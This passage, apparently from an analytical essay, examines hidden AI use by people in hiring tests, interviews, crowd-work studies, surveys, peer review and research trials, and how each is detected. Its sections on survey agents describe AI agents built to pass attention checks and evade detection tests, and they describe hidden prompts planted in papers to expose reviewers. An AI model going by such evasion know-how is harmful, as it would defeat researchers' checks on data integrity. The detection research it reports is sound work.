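Suppose a candidate's ability estimate is 1.8 at home, with a standard error of 0.2, and 0.6 under supervision, with a standard error of 0.4. Then *z* is 1.2 / 0.447, or about 2.7. An employer using a threshold of 2.32, which about 1 per cent of honest candidates should exceed by chance, would flag this candidate. If the supervised estimate were 0.9, *z* would be about 2.0 and the employer would not flag the candidate.

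*Cheating on Unproctored Internet Test Applications* (Aguado, Vidal and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to 954 people who had passed a Spanish company's unsupervised test of English grammar. The supervised test, which had only ten questions, flagged 132 of them (13.8 per cent), when about ten would be expected by chance. Flagged candidates also took nearly six seconds longer per question than their scores at home would predict.

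Some flagged candidates may still have been honest. Some people pass a first test partly by luck and tend to score lower on the second, and others get more anxious under supervision. Aguado and colleagues therefore did not reject anyone on the basis of a flag alone. They gave each flagged candidate 20 more supervised questions, which cleared five of the 132, and then replaced the score from home with the score from the longer supervised test.

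The check also misses some cheats. In simulations, it caught 54 to 60 per cent of candidates of average or higher ability whose cheating had raised their score by one unit. If it caught 60 per cent of cheats and flagged only 1 per cent of honest candidates, the true share of cheats would be about 22 per cent. Sanz, Luzardo and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Cheating Methods on Unproctored Internet Tests*, tested five ways of judging the discrepancy on simulated candidates and found small gains hard to detect. An employer that cannot accept these misses can give everyone who passes the first round a full supervised test.

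Cheating rates probably vary a lot between tests. Nye, Do and colleagues, in *Two-step testing in employee selection*, found no evidence of cheating among 856 applicants, but they used a test of perceptual speed, which leaves little time to get help. The Spanish candidates had more time and did not know that a supervised test might follow. Warning candidates about the supervised test should deter some of them from cheating.

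Retesting applicants under supervision should catch help from a chatbot as well as it catches help from a friend. In simulations, Makransky and Glas (2011), in *Unproctored Internet test verification*, found that cheating could badly damage a test's validity and that a supervised confirmation test could restore it. An adaptive version of the confirmation test was just over a quarter as long and detected cheating just as well.

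### How many applicants use AI in tests?

Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026) asked 5,675 applicants in 2024 and 3,356 in 2025 whether they had used AI in a hiring test (*Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*). According to HR Reporter's *What's an effective way to curb genAI use by job candidates?*, the share who admitted it rose from under 3 per cent to over 23 per cent. The actual rise may have been smaller, because up to 19 per cent of the 2024 applicants said they had combined AI with other tools, such as search engines.

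In 2025, some applicants first read a notice that AI was strictly prohibited and that using it might lead to a review of their answers. About 10 per cent of them admitted using it. The warning may well have reduced AI use, but it also gave applicants more reason to lie, so the survey cannot show how much of the fall in admitted use was due to less AI use rather than less honesty.

Dabdoub and Pool's *Testing After ChatGPT* examined real applicants' scores on two cognitive tests and a personality test instead of relying on self-reports. Average scores hardly changed after ChatGPT came out, but cheating by a few applicants would barely affect the average. If 3 per cent of applicants used AI and each gained half a standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.015 standard deviations. Employers hire from the top of the list, where a few inflated scores matter much more.

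### Can interviewers notice AI help?

A candidate can have AI suggest answers during a live remote interview, as in a remote oral exam. Tech Times UK's *It's Like an Autocue* (2026) reports a survey by the Institute of Student Employers, which represents British graduate recruiters. Two-thirds of the employers surveyed reported at least one graduate misusing AI in an interview, and 47 per cent reported AI use in online assessments.

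These figures count employers, so they can be high even if cheating is rare. If interviewers noticed AI use in only 1 per cent of interviews, an employer holding 110 interviews would have about a two in three chance of seeing at least one case. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, published a smaller survey of 63 interviewers. Among those at large technology companies, 81 per cent had suspected a candidate of using AI and 31 per cent had caught one.

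The best-known experiment comes from interviewing.io, a company that sells practice interviews to engineers and helps employers recruit them, so it profits when either group worries about interviews. Mroczka describes the experiment in *How hard is it to cheat in technical interviews with ChatGPT?* The company told experienced engineers to rely on ChatGPT in mock interviews, and the interviewers thought the study was about the consistency of their decisions. Some interviewers asked questions copied from LeetCode, a website of practice programming problems, while others altered LeetCode questions or wrote their own.

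| Type of question | Usable interviews | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from LeetCode | 11 | 73% |
| Altered LeetCode question | 9 | 67% |
| Custom question | 12 | 25% |
| Ordinary mock interviews on the site | – | 53% |

No interviewer raised cheating as a concern, although they had several chances to do so in the survey afterwards. When candidates failed to understand ChatGPT's answers, interviewers attributed this to lack of practice.

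This striking result is easy to overstate because the interviews had sound but no video, the company had chosen candidates who thought they could cheat without getting caught, and nobody had asked the interviewers to look for AI. By the 3/*n* rule, zero detections in 32 interviews is compatible with a true detection rate as high as about 9 per cent. The pass rates are also uncertain, because even if ChatGPT made no difference, a group of 11 ordinary candidates would pass at least eight interviews about one time in six.

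Mroczka advises employers to write custom questions. This was sensible advice when the experiment came out, by early 2024, but it is much weaker now. In 2023 Hume wrote a live interview question specifically to resist Claude, and two later models solved it in turn. The low pass rate on custom questions may also have been misleading at the time, because the company told candidates not to use their own skills, while a real cheat would combine those skills with AI.

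Chris Morrow, who runs a recruitment agency in Manchester, told Tech Times UK that candidates who cheat can be recognised by delays, phrases such as "That's a good question", and overly formal language. The agency ends interviews when it detects AI use. As in oral exams, honest candidates may also pause or speak formally if they are nervous or using a second language.

### In-person interviews and trial work

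The Pragmatic Engineer's *How GenAI is reshaping tech hiring* predicted that bans on AI would be hard or impossible to enforce in remote interviews. Some employers have returned to in-person interviews. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would bring back at least one in-person round to check that candidates knew the fundamentals. According to Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026), more than half of the 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers surveyed by the software company Greenhouse had added a human interview. An added video interview would do much less to prevent hidden help than one in person.

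An employer can hold only the final round in person. For example, it could interview 30 people remotely, then invite the best five to its office and ask them to extend or explain what they did in the remote round. This works like a verification test and has the same weakness, because a cheat can push an honest candidate into sixth place, and that candidate is never invited. Inviting more people reduces this problem but requires more travel and staff time.

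Trial work is the most direct evidence an employer can get. If the job allows AI, a candidate who uses it and does well in a paid week of real work has shown that they can do the job. But trial work is the least practical stage to offer widely, because people who already have a job may be unable to take a week off.

### Interviews that allow AI

If a job involves using AI every day, an employer may have no reason to ban it from the interview. Canva, an Australian design software company, announced in June 2025 that it expected engineering candidates to use AI tools in technical interviews. Its interviewers look at whether candidates can break down a vague request, make sound technical decisions and find faults in AI-written code. Anthropic instead scores the finished solution to its take-home puzzles, so using AI well helps candidates only if it leads to a better result.

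Evidence that such interviews predict job performance is limited. Hume reports that early scores on the puzzles "correlate well with the caliber of candidates' past work", but gives no figure, and past work is not the same as later performance. The evidence is slightly better for the original take-home test, which also allowed AI. Its first outstanding scorer soon found a way around a software fault that was blocking a launch, and the company hired several of its best engineers as new graduates, largely on their test results.

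These success stories are about people Anthropic hired, so they do not show how well the people it rejected would have done. An employer could get better evidence by giving a new test to everyone it hires for a year, without using the scores in its decisions, and then comparing the scores with managers' ratings. Even that would miss people rejected at other stages, and by the end of the year a new model might have changed what the test measures.

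### When an employer rejects the wrong person

Suppose that 10 of 100 interview candidates secretly use AI. An interviewer spots half of them and wrongly suspects 10 per cent of the 90 honest candidates. The employer rejects all 14 suspects, nine of whom are honest. At a university, that would mean nine wrongful accusations and perhaps several appeals. The employer still has 81 honest candidates to choose from and may never learn of its mistake, because the nine probably receive the same rejection as everyone else.

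False suspicions can add up for candidates. A candidate whom one in ten interviewers wrongly suspects of using AI will lose about one opportunity in every ten interviews. If halting speech raises that rate to four in ten, the candidate will lose about four, probably without finding out why.

Cawley (2026), in *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people*, reports that 90 per cent of recruiters in a survey admitted turning away real candidates they had thought were AI. This is a share of recruiters, so it does not show how often this happens to candidates. O'Bannon (2026), in *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire*, describes another survey, in which 82 per cent of hiring managers were concerned about applicants using AI, while 87 per cent used it in hiring themselves. The two positions are consistent if the employer wants to measure the applicant's own ability, but many applicants will understandably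 find them hypocritical.

Robie and colleagues found that applicants mostly used AI for demanding questions or to clarify confusing instructions, according to HR Reporter. Help with a hard question defeats the purpose of a reasoning test, but help with unclear instructions may not, and employers could prevent some of that second use by writing clearer instructions. The researchers warn that aggressive detection could hurt people who used AI for fairly harmless reasons.

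Employers can reject applicants without proving misconduct, but discrimination law still limits how they select people. Under the US Civil Rights Act, a test or rule that excludes a much larger share of one ethnic or national group than of another can be unlawful even if nobody intended it, unless the employer shows that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. If an interviewer rejected candidates on suspicion, and 60 per cent of one national group but 42 per cent of another remained, the ratio would be 0.7. In 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but candidates can also sue under the Act.

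British law has a similar rule on indirect discrimination, and both countries require employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants. A ban on AI could therefore be open to legal challenge if it also stops a disabled candidate from using software they would have in the job. The employer has a stronger case if it can name a skill that the job requires people to use without AI.

These laws are hard to use when candidates do not know why an employer rejected them. An employer could test how fair its suspicions are by recording each one and inviting a random few of the suspected candidates to an in-person interview anyway. If most of them did as well there as candidates nobody had suspected, interviewers would have to stop trusting their instincts about pauses and formal language.

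## Studies and evaluations that need unaided people

Hidden AI help can make a study's findings wrong even if no participant is worse off, whereas in hiring it can keep an honest applicant from getting a job.

### Crowd work and surveys

Many studies of human behaviour use crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments through platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West reran part of an earlier study on MTurk, asking workers to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The original researchers wanted to know what information people lose when they summarise, so a chatbot's summary would have been useless to them. Workers earned $1 for roughly four minutes' work, a rate of $15 an hour, which rose to $60 an hour for anyone who used a chatbot to finish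 in one minute.

Veselovsky and colleagues trained their own detector on summaries from before ChatGPT and summaries written by ChatGPT. It classified 21 of the 46 new summaries (46 per cent) as AI-written, or 15 (33 per cent) when they counted only those it rated at least 98 per cent likely to be AI-written. With so few summaries, the confidence intervals for the two figures together span 20 to 61 per cent. As a separate check, they used typing records, which showed that only five summaries involved no pasting. The detector classified all five as human at the stricter threshold.

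A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that about a third of 168 Prolific workers had used AI on the same task (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). The researchers then tried to reduce AI use in an experiment with 720 workers. The table shows the estimated percentage who used AI in each group.

| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting blocked |
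|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6 | 21.5 | 24.1 |
| Request to use one's own words | 28.5 | 19.8 | 19.3 |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0 | 15.9 | 15.8 |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut AI use by more than 40 per cent. Each group had only about 80 people, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. The image is probably a weaker obstacle now that chatbots can read screenshots. If pasting is blocked, researchers can no longer use it as evidence of AI use.

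Asking people afterwards whether they had used AI was unreliable. Of 31 workers whose AI use was obvious from their speed or from traces of ChatGPT in the text, only 11 admitted it. In the group that was directly asked not to use AI but faced no obstacle to using it, 3 per cent admitted using it, while an estimated 24 per cent had.

The direct request also seemed to make honest work worse. Among summaries that the detector classified as human, those written after a direct request kept fewer of the abstract's important keywords. The detector may have missed AI assistance in some of the better summaries from the other groups, which could explain the difference.

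*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* gives a more recent estimate, based on typing records from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9 per cent submitted text that they had apparently not typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. This doesn't show that AI use had fallen since 2023, because the tasks were different and anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer would have counted as honest.

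Suppose a psychologist shows half of the participants a sad film and asks everyone to describe their mood. If a chatbot answers for 9 per cent of each group and ignores the film, the difference between the groups shrinks by 9 per cent. In simulations from the same study, the loss was about 10 per cent. The number of participants needed rises with the inverse square of the effect, so a 10 per cent loss alone would require about 23 per cent more people (1/0.9² ≈ 1.23). In the simulations, the increase was up to 30 per cent.

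Chatbots can also exaggerate an effect if they infer what the researcher hopes to find. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) introduces an AI respondent that completes whole surveys without a person. It inferred the purpose of a well-known political science experiment in 85 to 96 per cent of trials, depending on the version.

### Can an AI agent take the whole survey?

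Survey researchers have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree", to remove careless people. Westwood's agent passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attempts at such checks. It also declined 97.7 per cent of tasks meant to expose AI by being easy for it but too hard for most people.

Few fake respondents could change the headline of a close poll. If a candidate leads by one point in a poll of 1,600 people, the lead is 16 people, and 17 fake supporters of the opponent would reverse it. For seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign, Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fakes would have been enough. (A careful reader should not have put much faith in those leads anyway. Producing a lead outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97.)

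*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that completing a survey from a link is much easier than getting into a panel and staying in it, because panel companies check identities and track accounts over time. It also criticizes Westwood for withholding the agent's code. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction between completing a survey and getting into a panel is a good one. Westwood showed that an agent could answer like a person, but didn't show that many agents were doing so.

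Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how common such agents are. They tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person, then kept the five that most reliably distinguished people from agents. Of the people surveyed in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who did so ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on MTurk. Assuming the tests caught every agent, correcting for false positives would reduce Prolific's figure to 3.7 per cent ((6.0 − 2.4) / 97.6) and leave MTurk's at about 40.

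An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that Zhang and colleagues never caught. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. People who take surveys for money would lose money by using it, but a government or campaign that wants to influence a poll might accept that loss. The cost will also probably fall.

The suspect responses changed at least one result. When asked how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI, MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people surveyed in person. After Zhang and colleagues removed everyone who had failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

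*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes two checks that Prolific now sells. The first uses more than 15 kinds of behaviour, such as switching tabs, to find people who use AI for written answers, and has a reported false positive rate of 0.6 per cent. The second looks for automated agents and made no mistakes in a company test. In the same test, ordinary attention checks caught only 32 per cent of the agents and wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the people.

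Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that ran the agent check on about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and flagged fewer than 1 per cent. At MTurk it flagged around 16 per cent of 400. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot examine the check. False positives cannot be a large problem if it flags so few responses, but it could be missing agents unlike the five Prolific tested. Still, Zhang's independent results also suggest that agents are rare on Prolific and common on MTurk. For most panels, people who get help from a chatbot are probably a larger problem than agents, and neither study was designed to find them.

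### Peer review at two AI conferences

A conference asks several people to review each paper because their judgements differ. If three of them paste in the same chatbot's opinion, the conference gets one opinion instead of three.

In November 2025, authors at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI meeting, complained about AI-written reviews. ICLR let reviewers use AI for spelling and grammar, but having it write the whole review could breach the code of ethics. Emi (2025) reports in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that Pangram's detector classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. The detector classified no reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated, so false alarms on purely human writing are unlikely to explain the result.

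It is much less certain how many of those 15,899 reviewers had written a draft themselves and asked AI to improve it. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two detectors on reviews of about 600 ICLR papers. Pangram's detector classified 24 per cent as fully AI-generated and 32 per cent as human work that AI had refined. The other detector's figures were 5 and 61 per cent. Nobody knows the true figures, and the difference matters because ICLR allowed some polishing. If 5 per cent is right, about 3,800 reviews were fully AI-generated instead of 15,899.

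*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) offers some evidence that Pangram's flags are accurate. Authors had accused 58 reviews of being AI-written, and Pangram had flagged 50 of them as fully AI-generated. If the accusations were unrelated to the flags, one would expect about 12. But Pangram had published its results for every review, so some authors may have checked them before complaining. Authors also tend to complain about blatant cases, which are weak evidence of how well Pangram handles borderline ones.

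Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that fully AI-generated reviews gave papers an average score of 4.4, compared with 4.1 for human reviews. Emi concludes that reviewers were leaving their judgement to AI as well as their writing. That may be true, but reviewers in a hurry might be both more generous and more likely to use AI. Comparing AI and human reviews of the same papers would at least rule out differences between the papers as the explanation.

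ICLR responded by using detectors only to choose which papers and reviews to check. It would act only when a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as invented references, and the reviewers responsible could have their own papers rejected. This protects honest reviewers from false alarms, but reviewers who submit competent AI reviews are unlikely to be penalized.

ICML tried to reduce violations by letting reviewers express a preference between its two policies. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of past reviewers to which only 74 of 500 people replied. About 40 per cent of respondents strongly preferred a total ban, and about 30 per cent strongly preferred to use AI. ICML then applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

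Even so, the hidden marks in the papers exposed 795 reviews by 506 of these reviewers. ICML deleted the reviews and removed from the reviewer pool the 51 people who had broken the rule in more than half of their reviews. It also rejected papers by 398 of the 506. The other 108 had no paper to reject because they were not reviewing in return for a submission of their own.

ICML says the 795 were about 1 per cent of all reviews, but this understates how often people broke the ban, because the total includes reviews under the permissive policy. If half of all reviews were under the ban, the rate was about 2 per cent. The check worked only when a reviewer gave the marked file to a model and pasted the answer without much editing. In tests, most models responded to the marks more than 80 per cent of the time, but the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period. ICML accepts that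 it may have caught only the most careless reviewers.

The check almost never flags an honest reviewer. ICML estimated the chance of even one false flag among all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000.

The Transmitter reports that scientists have criticised conferences for using hidden prompts to catch reviewers, although Nihar Shah, ICML's integrity chair, described "overwhelming support" from researchers. The penalty is easier to object to than the method because, under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a reviewer's violation can lead to the rejection of every paper they wrote or co-wrote, whatever its merit. Innocent co-authors could lose months of work. Deleting reviews also left some papers with too few, so the organisers had to find replacements.

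### Human baselines for AI benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing AI models, and a human baseline is the score that people get on the same questions. Suppose that unaided people average 60 and a model scores 80. If 30 per cent of the people in the baseline secretly submit the model's answers, their average becomes

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66

The model's lead shrinks from 20 points to 14. If the model instead scored 40, the same cheating would lower the human average to 54, and people's lead would also shrink from 20 points to 14. Hidden AI use of this kind therefore makes the gap between people and the model look smaller than it is, whichever scores higher. People who use AI only when they are stuck could do better than either an unaided person or the model, and the baseline would then exaggerate human ability even more.

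In the study of typing records, the 9 per cent who apparently had outside help scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. They would have raised the average by at most 0.14 standard deviations (0.09 × 1.5), which is small. Cheating can distort a baseline much more easily if it reports the best human score. If 9 per cent of participants cheat, a group of 20 has an 85 per cent chance of including at least one cheat (1 − 0.91²⁰), and that person may well get the top score.

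Veselovsky and colleagues warned in 2023 that hidden AI use would spoil the human answers researchers use to check AI. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about studies that compare human and machine behaviour.

Studies of AI detection in surveys have collected human baselines in two ways. Gordon recruited 125 people with the highest approval ratings on Prolific. But a high rating shows only that earlier researchers accepted someone's work, and researchers accept plenty of AI-assisted work. Zhang's team used a much more convincing method, surveying people face to face. They also used their baseline to identify some bad tests, which more than 16 per cent of real people failed. Without it, they might have mistaken those people for AI agents.

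A baseline also needs a clear rule about tools. Candidates could use AI in Anthropic's take-home test, so the best human score that Claude matched came from someone with access to AI. That comparison is useful to an employer, but it does not show how good engineers are without AI. Anyone publishing a human baseline should state which tools people could use, whether anyone watched them, and how many results the researchers excluded.

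### Trials with a no-AI group

Researchers can measure how much AI helps people at work by randomly assigning some tasks to be done without it. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this with 16 experienced software developers in early 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where AI was allowed.

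METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less time. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

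If developers in a trial like this secretly use AI when they shouldn't, the measured effect shrinks:

observed effect = true effect × (*u*₁ − *u*₀)

Here *u*₁ is the share of tasks on which people actually use AI when they may, and *u*₀ is the share on which they use it when they may not. Suppose AI saves 30 minutes on a task, developers use it on 90 per cent of the tasks where METR allows it, and they secretly use it on 20 per cent of the others. The trial will show a saving of

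30 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 21 minutes

A researcher who knows both rates can recover the 30 minutes by dividing 21 by 0.7, if AI saves about the same time on every task and the instruction affects the time only through AI use. The division also widens the confidence interval, so the trial would need about twice as many tasks to be as precise as one with perfect compliance (1/0.7² ≈ 2.04).

The same problem affects ICML, which used random assignment partly to compare outcomes under its two review policies. Reviewers who secretly use AI under the ban will make the policies look more alike than they are.

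METR's main difficulty was selection, which happens before anyone can break a rule. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others declined to join at all, and METR probably made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

Imagine 100 equally long tasks. AI saves 10 per cent of the time on 60 of them and 50 per cent on the other 40, so the average saving is 26 per cent. If developers hold back half of the second group, the average for the remaining 80 is

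(60 × 10 + 20 × 50) / 80 = 20 per cent

Even if everyone in this trial followed the rules, the answer would still be 20. Dividing by the difference in AI use would not help, because the missing tasks never entered the trial.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the slowest no-AI tasks, working without AI will look faster than it is, and AI will seem less useful.

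### Comparing the remedies

A supervised laboratory is the best protection against hidden AI use, but it can worsen selection bias because participants have to travel and give up their usual tools. Rilla and colleagues suggest a more convenient alternative, live video sessions in which participants answer aloud. Supervising 200 half-hour sessions one at a time would take 100 hours, while supervising them in groups of ten in a laboratory would take 10 hours. Recording the sessions would let other researchers check them later, but some people will refuse to take part on camera.

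Panels of known participants are a much cheaper way to keep out automated agents. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an open survey about foot care that received 32 responses in three weeks and then jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. Panels can also help against an older kind of fraud, in which people abroad take surveys for money. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes evidence that many apparent bots were such people. But a panel does not stop its real members from asking a chatbot for help, as the Prolific studies show.

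Paying people a dollar per summary rewards speed, which gives them a reason to use AI. An hourly wage or a fixed session length should remove that reason. METR already paid by the hour, though, and its developers still disliked working without AI. They were working on their own projects, so slower work meant less progress, which the wage did not make up for. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

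METR could also give everyone the same tasks, which would stop developers from withholding tasks but make the work less like their real jobs. It could instead assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. METR expects this to make developers less selective about which tasks they submit but to deter even more of them from taking part, and it would make the results less precise.

Measuring actual AI use is worthwhile in any of these designs, but asking participants at the end is not accurate enough. In the example of the 30-minute saving, suppose that only 11 in 31 secret users confess, as in the crowd-work experiment. The researcher would estimate secret use at 7 per cent instead of the true 20, divide 21 minutes by 0.83, and get a saving of about 25 minutes. Screen recordings or software logs would usually give a better estimate of secret use, though they would miss a chatbot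 on a second device.

If researchers need good summaries more than they need to know how people summarise, they can allow AI and ask participants to disclose it. Participants then have less reason to lie, and the researchers can analyse assisted and unassisted answers separately. Because participants choose whether to use AI, a difference between the two groups would not show the effect of AI. Disclosure is not enough for a psychology experiment or a human baseline, which needs unaided work.
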